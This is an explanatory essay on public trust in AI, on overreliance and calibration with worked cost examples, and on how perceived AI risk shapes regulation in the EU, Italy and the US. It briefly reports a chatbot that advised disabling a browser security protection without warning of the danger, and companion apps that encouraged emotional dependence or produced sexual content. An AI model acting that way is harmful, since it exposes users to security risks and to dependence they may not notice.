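Between April and July 2026, Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for a study with Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Worry was unusually high in seven wealthy Western countries, ranging from 57% of adults who had heard of AI in Malta to 74% in the United States. Yet an average of 29% of people in those seven countries used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30, according to *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026). Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

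It would be easy to conclude that using AI makes people worry, but within the United States daily users were the least worried group:

| Americans' use of AI | Feel worried about AI | Strongly trust its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 68% | 45% |
| Weekly | 80% (all less frequent users) | 26% |
| Less than weekly | 80% (all less frequent users) | 15% |
| Never | 74% | 8% |

The pattern was the same in Canada, where 54% of daily users were worried, compared with 72% of less frequent users and 69% of people who had never used AI. Both comparisons can be correct, because wealthy Western countries differ from other countries in many ways besides AI use. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic, with Singapore as an exception. Singapore also had the highest daily use in Gallup's survey, at 46%, and more than 80% of Singaporeans who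 knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). So neither wealth nor heavy use is enough to make a country's people worry.

As with Chapman University's survey, it is unclear whether using AI reassures people. A Gallup scientist interviewed in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) called this "the biggest unanswered question". In both countries, occasional users were slightly more worried than people who had never tried AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if use simply reassured people. However, the differences were three to six points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

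About two thirds of Americans who use AI every day also worry about it. One reason is that the worry is often about other people. In focus groups for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025), most participants said AI had made some of their own tasks easier, but they often worried about its effects on society, especially on children. In a Pew survey that prorevnews (2026) reported, 40% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively, while 31% expected it to affect them negatively.

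Refusing to use AI also does very little to reduce the danger. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs can't prevent that by writing their own emails, and may fall behind colleagues who use a chatbot. The share of Americans using AI daily for work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and some of these users may have had little choice.

People can use AI without trusting it. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* describes a 2025 study in which 50% of Australians used AI regularly but only 36% were willing to trust it, so at least 14% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Laughlin (2026) found in *AI Trust Report 2026* that trust in the AI industry had weakened since October 2025 while use kept rising, and that most consumers trusted themselves to use AI. Drivers are similarly confident about partial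 automation, which they expect to be able to correct.

### What keeps people from using AI

Asked what stops people using AI, 57% of respondents to the Australian survey SARA named privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. Noetel reports that lack of knowledge was not the top barrier and that only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. A larger survey, run with Google and described in Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), found that concern about personal data and a lack of training and skills both kept some people from using AI.

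Neither of SARA's leading barriers is about wrong answers. A person who doesn't want a company to keep their medical questions may believe the chatbot would answer them perfectly, so better accuracy would not change their mind. But these are the reasons people gave in a survey, and some respondents might start using AI if their employer or friends did, even with no change in privacy.

### When it pays to check

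Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Poorly calibrated users err by accepting wrong output or rejecting correct output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) calls the attitudes behind these errors overtrust and undertrust.

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, each error costs the user $200, and a $4 check catches every error. The expected cost per output is:

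without checking: 0.05 × $200 = $10

with checking: $4

Checking therefore saves $6 per output. But a user who believes only 1% of outputs are wrong expects to lose $2 by not checking, so they won't pay $4 to check.

Now suppose that checking is impossible and that each use is worth $15 before counting errors. Errors cost an average of $10 per use, so a user gains $15 − $10 = $5 on average. A user who believes the error rate is 10% expects to lose $5 per use ($15 − $20 = −$5), so they don't use the system and miss out on the $5 average gain.

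A mistaken belief about the error rate does harm only if it changes what the user does. At these prices, checking saves money whenever the error rate is above 2%, so a user who believes it is 3% is wrong but still checks. If an error cost only $50, checking would save money only above 8%, and never checking would be sensible at lower error rates. Surveys of how often people check therefore can't measure overreliance on their own. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The study also found that over half had made mistakes at work because they relied too much on AI, which is better evidence that many should have checked.

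A user can easily come to believe that an AI tool makes errors in 1% of its outputs when the true rate is 5%. At that true rate, someone who notices only one in five errors will see errors in about 1% of outputs. Even a user who spots every error has a 36% chance of seeing none in the first 20 outputs.

A user's accurate estimate of the error rate also becomes outdated when the system changes. If a new version reduces the error rate to 1%, the careless user's belief becomes correct, and the careful user who still checks everything wastes $2 per output.

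### Medical, legal and coding advice

In real use, the error rate depends on the user as well as the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

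| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. They often left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always pick out its good suggestions. A patient who had read that the model was wrong 5% of the time would have been far too optimistic about their own chances. The participants were only imagining an illness, though, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

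*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people believe bad advice, which a low success rate doesn't show. The researchers showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and others by a language model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were often willing to follow them. The researchers deliberately included inaccurate answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong.

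In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from lawyers. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance. Preferring the model's advice is a mistake only if that advice is worse, and people's willingness to act on it doesn't show whether it is.

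Programmers can misjudge how much AI tools help them, even though they can run their code to see whether it works. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. AI was allowed on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programming with AI now. The misjudgment is more likely to have lasted, since hardly anyone does the same task with and without AI to compare the times.

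### How wording affects trust

A chatbot can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so people who don't know enough to judge the content may judge the writing instead. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and estimate the chance that its answers were correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident in its answers even though those answers were no more accurate.

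Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted answers more when they came with references, even invented or irrelevant ones. People who looked the references up lost some of that trust, so references help readers who check them and may mislead others.

Wording can also make people more careful. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations to express as much doubt as the model's internal probabilities implied, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier experiment with medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that answers beginning with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. This works only if the system expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, because hedging every answer equally would not help users decide which ones to check.

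General warnings can make people reject good advice as well as bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that didn't state the answer outright. The 400 participants answered difficult questions, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve people's decisions about when to rely on the model, because people also rejected more good advice. In the worked example, a warning that convinced everyone the error rate was 10% would save $6 per output for the user who had not been checking, but would cost $5 per use for anyone who couldn't check and gave up a useful tool.

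### Algorithm aversion

Before chatbots, psychologists were more concerned that people trusted computers too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered people a bonus for accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, and had them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

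Later experiments narrowed this finding. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered, which suggests that people wanted some control more than they wanted to correct particular errors. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Forecasting professionals, however, gave the algorithm's advice less weight and were less accurate as a result.

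The 2015 and 2019 results are compatible, because the participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* generally had not seen the algorithm fail. People may begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. Chatbot users can change an answer or ask again, which gives them the kind of control that reduced aversion in the 2018 study. They often don't learn that an answer was wrong, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments were shown the true result.

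### What happens after a false answer

People who catch a chatbot inventing facts seem to keep using it, whereas they would abandon it if algorithm aversion worked the same way for chatbots. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about these errors in the winter of 2024–25. Five had never used a chatbot. Among the rest, 49% said the errors had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Only two people described cutting back on chatbots as a supporting tool.

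Ryser and colleagues interpret this as calibration, because many participants trusted the chatbot more for trivial questions than for important ones. One said they trusted it completely if a mistake would be harmless, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". It is sensible to check answers more often when mistakes matter more, but a question being trivial doesn't make the chatbot less likely to get it wrong. The study also didn't measure the answers' accuracy. Someone whose trust stayed the same may have expected errors all along, or may have ignored them.

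The 31% is hard to interpret too. A few participants had not known that chatbots invent facts, and seem to have lost trust when they saw an example in the questionnaire. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. That single example may have lowered their trust more than months of use had, which suggests that they had missed earlier errors.

In the same survey, 38% said they always checked the chatbot's answers, 51% sometimes did and 11% never did. Some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. Others checked only when an answer seemed strange, and whether that works depends on whether wrong answers look strange. Take 1,000 outputs from the system in the worked example, 50 of them wrong:

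| What the user checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $10,000 |
| Everything | 0 | $4,000 |
| 200 strange-looking outputs, containing 40 of the errors | 10 | $2,800 |
| 200 strange-looking outputs, containing only 10 of the errors | 40 | $8,800 |

A user with good instincts about which answers to check does better than one who checks everything. But if errors look no stranger than correct answers, checking on instinct is hardly better than not checking, though the user may still feel careful. Errors are more likely to look like correct answers when the writing is fluent.

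### What users complain about and what they miss

Complaints show which errors people do notice. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to sort the reported problems into seven categories from a US government framework for AI risk. On average, 61.3% of the problems reported for each chatbot were about reliability, such as false statements and inconsistent answers. Across all reports, 6.39% were about safety, 4.52% about unfair treatment, 3.85% about privacy and 1.23% about unexplained decisions.

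Li and colleagues suggest that users mostly report problems that are immediately apparent. A false date is easy to spot, but a person who gets worse career advice because of their sex would have to see what the chatbot tells someone else to notice. Misuse of personal data may leave no visible trace. The low figure for privacy contrasts sharply with SARA's 57%. Reddit's chatbot users had already decided to use the product, while people who refused because of privacy had little reason to post there.

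Some complaints describe harms that only an expert would have caught. One programmer reported that ChatGPT had suggested turning off a browser security protection for a whole website to fix a small problem, without mentioning the danger. A beginner might have done it, seen the problem disappear and concluded that the advice was good.

Other harms develop slowly. A user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) believed they couldn't do certain things, and noticed that chatbots only helped them find workarounds and never questioned the belief. Another user compared a chatbot update to watching a friend "being slowly lobotomized". People may not realise how attached they have become to a chatbot until it changes.

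These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs. The sorting was also imperfect, and the language model chose the same category as the researchers in 87% of a test sample. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of the reliability complaints as unfairness, those errors would make up about a quarter of the unfairness category, because there were so many reliability complaints.

### Which tools people refuse and which risky uses spread

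No study has counted the useful tools that people turn down, but the reasons they give suggest where this is most likely to happen. Privacy concerns should matter most for tasks that require personal details, such as understanding a medical letter or filling in a benefit form, where a chatbot could save people a lot of trouble. Refusing can be the right choice. In the worked example where checking is impossible, a user gains $5 on average from the system, so a person who would pay $6 to keep the information private is right to refuse even if they know the exact error rate. If the company would have protected the data, that person misses out on a benefit, but they have no easy way to find out whether it would have.

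Algorithm aversion is more likely to keep people from tools whose mistakes they can see. A forecast of sales or exam results eventually proves right or wrong, so users will regularly see a model make mistakes even if it is better than any human forecaster. They may then go back to a person who makes larger errors.

Risky uses spread more easily when the benefit is immediate and the harm is slow or hard to notice. Using an AI summary without checking it saves an hour today, and the user may never find out if it left something out. Companion apps, which offer conversation and friendship, can comfort a lonely person the same evening, while dependence takes longer to develop. Verian's *Understanding Australians' reactions to artificial intelligence* reports that over a quarter of Australians who had used such apps felt the app encouraged emotional dependence. Roughly one in eight said it had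 produced sexual content or discouraged real-world relationships. Only users who recognised a problem could report it, so the true figures could be higher.

Verian also found that Australians with a disability were significantly more likely than others to confide in chatbots about personal struggles. Some may underestimate the risk of depending on a chatbot, but others may understand it well and have nobody else to talk to, and a warning would not help them much.

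## How perceived risk shapes regulation

An AI safety rule is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the burden it imposes, just as checking a chatbot's answers makes sense only if errors are common or serious enough. Users can count the errors they notice, but legislators worried about an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count, so they rely on forecasts, public opinion and the most recent incidents. By December 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI, and the European Union had postponed many of its strictest rules.

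### When a safety rule is worth its cost

A simple test separates overreaction from complacency. A rule is worth having if

C < p × r × H

where C is its yearly cost, p is the yearly probability of the harm, r is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and H is the size of the harm. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and would halve the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The rule breaks even when

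p = $10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2% a year

A government is complacent if it does nothing when the true probability is higher, and is overreacting if it adopts the rule when the probability is lower.

Even a long record without a disaster can't show whether the annual probability is above or below 0.2%, because at 0.2% there is a 96% chance of going 20 years without one.

The worried and sceptical forecasters in the 2024 study of disagreement about AI gave median chances of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, those are about 0.29% and 0.0016% a year. The table applies both to a rule that costs $10 billion a year. The larger harm is the death of everyone alive, with each life valued at $1 million, far less than American agencies use:

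| Harm, and share prevented | Break-even probability | Yearly saving at 0.29% | Yearly saving at 0.0016% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion, half | 0.2% | $14.5 billion | $80 million |
| $8,000 trillion, half | 0.00025% | $11.6 trillion | $64 billion |
| $8,000 trillion, 1% | 0.0125% | $230 billion | $1.3 billion |

In the first row, each side can use the test to show that the other is wrong. But an existential catastrophe would cost vastly more than $10 trillion, and in the second row even the sceptics' estimate justifies the rule. A sceptic can still reject the rule by doubting that it would halve the risk, as the third row shows. That doubt is often reasonable, because a rule that binds companies in only one country, or relies on tests a model can recognise, may prevent very little. People argue about p far more than about r, although nobody has measured either.

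C is also uncertain, since it includes the benefits of products that the rule delays or prevents. A rule can pass the test and still be a bad choice. If p is 0.4% and H is $10 trillion, the $10 billion rule prevents an expected $20 billion of harm a year. A rule that cost $1 billion and prevented 45% of the harm would prevent $18 billion, leaving society $7 billion a year better off than the stricter rule would.

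### Precaution and irreversible harm

The Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations conference, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Arrow and Fisher set out a more exact economic argument for precaution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, it can be better to wait even when acting now looks profitable.

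Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case releasing it is worth $100 million, and a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefit. The expected values are:

| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is permanent, and a year of tests would reveal the danger | $45 million | $85.5 million |
| The company can withdraw a dangerous system after $100 million of damage | $90 million | $85.5 million |
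| Damage is permanent, and a year of tests would reveal nothing | $45 million | $35.5 million |

Releasing the system now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test in every row, but in the first row waiting is almost twice as good. Waiting loses this advantage if the company can reverse a mistaken release or if nobody learns anything from the delay. Supporters of a pause on advanced AI therefore need to say what researchers would learn during it. The forecasters' study is discouraging because most of the evidence that would have changed participants' minds was due after 2030. A pause could still help if it gave companies time to build better safeguards, which would raise r even if everyone remained just as unsure about p.

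Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that precaution against one danger usually creates another, so a principle that forbids every serious risk also forbids regulation. For example, if a government delays a medical AI system that would have saved a patient, that patient's death is an irreversible harm too. Sunstein still accepted a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes, provided that governments also count its costs.

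A second objection is that a large enough H makes any probability seem sufficient. Someone who values humanity's future at a trillion times the larger figure in the table could use a one-in-a-trillion risk to justify almost any sacrifice. But that is a reason to distrust calculations that use invented probabilities, and the sceptics' 0.0016% is far larger than one in a trillion.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

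Nuclear power is the usual example of overregulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year. It then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. Builders of half-finished reactors had to alter work they had already done, while interest on their loans accumulated. Plants completed after the accident generally cost far more than those completed before it.

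The accident can't explain the whole increase, because costs were rising quickly before 1979. Komanoff (1981), in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, estimated that the real cost of building American nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal. Orders for new reactors had also collapsed by the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Earlier safety rules caused part of the increase before 1979, so the timing is stronger evidence against blaming the reaction to the accident than against blaming regulation in general.

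*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for most of the later increase, and concluded that safety rules were one cause among several. But an engineer's pay also counts as an indirect expense when the engineer is waiting for an inspection or redrawing a pipe to meet a new standard, so the same figures can be used to blame either regulation or poor management. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found much milder increases in many other countries, and falling costs in some, so reactors don't inevitably become more expensive. Those countries differed from the United States in their designs and management as well as their rules, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

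The record of deaths is much clearer. Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, published by Our World in Data, gives these figures for accidents and air pollution:

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates it would cause one death every four years, while coal plants producing the same electricity would cause nearly 200 deaths a year. The coal figure comes from older European estimates, and plants with modern filters kill fewer people. The nuclear figure includes only a few hundred deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, though some estimates of later cancers run into the tens of thousands. But reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so another 30,000 deaths would raise the rate only to about 0.33 deaths per terawatt-hour.

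Fear of nuclear accidents did some measurable harm. Severnini (2017) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which closed two nuclear plants in 1985 as regulators stepped up inspections after Three Mile Island. Coal replaced almost all of the lost electricity, and birth weights fell in the most polluted areas.

Nuclear reactors may be safe partly because of the safety rules, so the present death rate is a poor guide to what would have happened under weaker rules, and it doesn't show that the rules were a waste. There is a strong case that burning coal instead of running reactors caused deaths, but the case against any particular rule is weaker because it depends on how many accidents that rule prevented, which nobody knows.

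### Asbestos and slow regulation

Governments regulated asbestos too late. Builders used the cheap, fireproof mineral for most of the twentieth century. Gee and Greenberg describe the delay in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). British factory inspectors reported harm from the dust in 1898. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Rules on dust followed in 1931, but they covered only some factory work, and officials seldom enforced them. Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999, and asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year there.

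Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, so current deaths are a misleading measure of current danger. If use doubles every ten years and the disease takes 30 years to kill, this year's deaths result from exposure when use was an eighth of what it is now. A regulator who counts deaths will then underestimate the harm from today's asbestos by a factor of eight.

People underestimated the danger of asbestos, although the original psychometric theory implies that its delayed and invisible harm should have frightened them. It was an ordinary material in schools and houses, and it killed factory workers and builders one at a time. Some manufacturers also knew of the danger and concealed it.

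Cost tests also slowed regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in the United States in 1989, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. By the agency's figures, the whole ban would have saved between 148 and 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million a life. But the part that covered asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved. The court was right that a ban can be worth its cost on average while parts of it are not. However, the agency had counted benefits over only 13 years, and the court would not let it justify the costs with later benefits it had not calculated. If a court accepts only quantified benefits, slow harms will look smaller than they are. The agency did not ban the remaining uses of the most common type of asbestos until 2024.

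### Italy's block of ChatGPT

AI regulators have sometimes acted much faster. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Liguori and Foco (2023) report that the Garante opened its urgent investigation after heavy media coverage and a data breach that exposed users' conversations. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data.

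The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, listed what OpenAI had to do before the service could return. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to that use, ask new users to declare that they were adults, and plan a stronger age check. The service returned at the end of April.

The block gave economists a rare chance to measure the losses from restricting AI. They compared the change in Italian programmers' activity on GitHub with the change over the same days in nearby countries, where ChatGPT remained available. This method controls for anything that affected all the countries equally, but it produced three very different results.

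*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 professional GitHub users and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 users. It found no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output, although they resolved slightly fewer routine problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. They may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which beginners find hard to spot.

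That study compared only four working days before the block with four after it, and a programming project often takes longer than that. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, with novices losing the most, and reduced a measure of how often programmers took up new languages by 8.4%.

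The longer study is the better guide to lasting effects. A loss of 6.4% for four weeks is about 0.5% of a year's work, so the block did little harm to programmers, although a permanent ban would have done substantial harm. Both figures are rough. The researchers counted actions such as saving code to a public project, which is a poor measure of the code's value. Programmers could also get round the block with software that hid their location, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot still worked, so a complete ban on such tools would have done more harm.

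Nobody has put a value on the privacy Italians gained, so the cost test can't be completed. The block was temporary and ended on stated conditions, which limited the damage if the authority was wrong. It was still an overreaction if OpenAI would have made the same changes to meet a deadline. The authority later fined the company €15 million, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court based its ruling almost entirely on a point of procedure, so the ruling doesn't show that the privacy concerns were unfounded.

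### Europe's AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act sets most of its rules in advance, according to how an AI system will be used. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists banned, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk tiers. Lima and colleagues asked the public about all of these except the limited-risk tier, where the rules mainly require transparency. The bans cover nine practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and the high-risk tier includes software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan.

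In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It changed the timetable as follows:

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
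| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on apps that create sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Officials delayed the rules because the technical standards weren't ready, not because they had found the systems to be safer. The Act lets companies show that they comply by following those standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A short delay is easy to defend, because enforcing the rules on time would have made companies pay to comply before they knew what compliance required, raising C and lowering r.

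Other critics think the delay doesn't go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". If the requirements cost more than the harm they prevent, delaying them doesn't remove the waste. Nobody has measured how often hiring or credit software treats people unfairly in Europe, so neither Raposo nor the Act's defenders can show that they are right.

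The one prohibition the Omnibus added concerns a harm that is easy to picture and has obvious victims. The rules it postponed cover harms that people seldom notice, such as software rejecting a job applicant. Psychological research on availability would predict that pattern. Another, simpler explanation is that a ban on one kind of app doesn't need a long technical standard.

### American laws and bills

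Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress debates stricter ones. The state requirements in this table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The descriptions of the federal bills come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main provisions |
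|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
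| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Outside evaluation of models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose their practices, while all three federal proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

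Even a cheap disclosure law may not be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $50 million a year and prevents 1% of a $10 trillion harm. It breaks even if the probability of that harm is 0.05% a year, which is lower than the 0.2% for the $10 billion rule but still far above the sceptics' estimate. The law's main value may be indirect, because incident reports would help regulators estimate p and decide whether they need stricter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of agreement on published safety frameworks.

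The SAFE AI Act would do the most to limit the risk of a catastrophe, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster is 0.2% and the measures would halve it, the delay adds $15 billion of expected harm. It could be worth that cost if it stops officials from writing rules that nobody knows how to follow, as they did in Europe.

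### Whether public concern becomes law

Public opinion seems to influence American policy, though less reliably than one might infer from polls on AI. Page and Shapiro examined 357 changes in public opinion between 1935 and 1979 in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. Random movement would have matched opinion half the time, and politicians can also lead opinion.

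Gilens and Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes. After accounting for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that this exaggerates the conflict between the rich and average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed about nine times in ten, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion mattered. When the two groups disagreed, the rich won only 53% of the time.

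Gilens and Page also found, in a result that is less disputed and more relevant to AI, that when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The American system gives opponents many chances to stop a bill, so support from a large majority of the public is often not enough. In 2013, when about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, a bill to require them failed with 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

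Legislators also care about how many people will base their vote on an issue, which polls about worry don't measure. Suppose 64% of voters want AI to slow down and 2% of them would change their vote over it, while 8% want it to go faster and 20% of them would change their vote. A politician who backs a slowdown gains 1.28% of voters and loses 1.6%. A small group whose income depends on AI could therefore outweigh a large, mildly worried majority. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for the newsletter Transformer found voters want the next president to support a slowdown. This may mean the balance is shifting, though voters can want this without choosing a president because of it.

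Lobbying mainly makes it harder to pass anything. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. Policy stayed the same on most issues, which suits whoever benefits from existing law. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, ran into this problem. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the draft as the best federal safety framework yet but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

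Europe formally invites the public to take part in drafting laws, but few people do. Lima and colleagues note that the Commission's second request for comments on the future AI Act drew only seven contributions from citizens, about 5% of the total.

A shock can end a legislative deadlock. In 1962 Congress was about to weaken a stalled drug bill when news spread that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. The bill soon passed. One of its main provisions required companies to prove that medicines work, although the scandal was about safety. A shock can therefore help whichever bill is ready, even one that addresses a different problem. That is a reason to draft good rules before a disaster and to examine the rules that follow one.

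The White House responded faster than Congress to alarming AI developments in 2026. After Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such dangers. In September, after AI developers' public warnings, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

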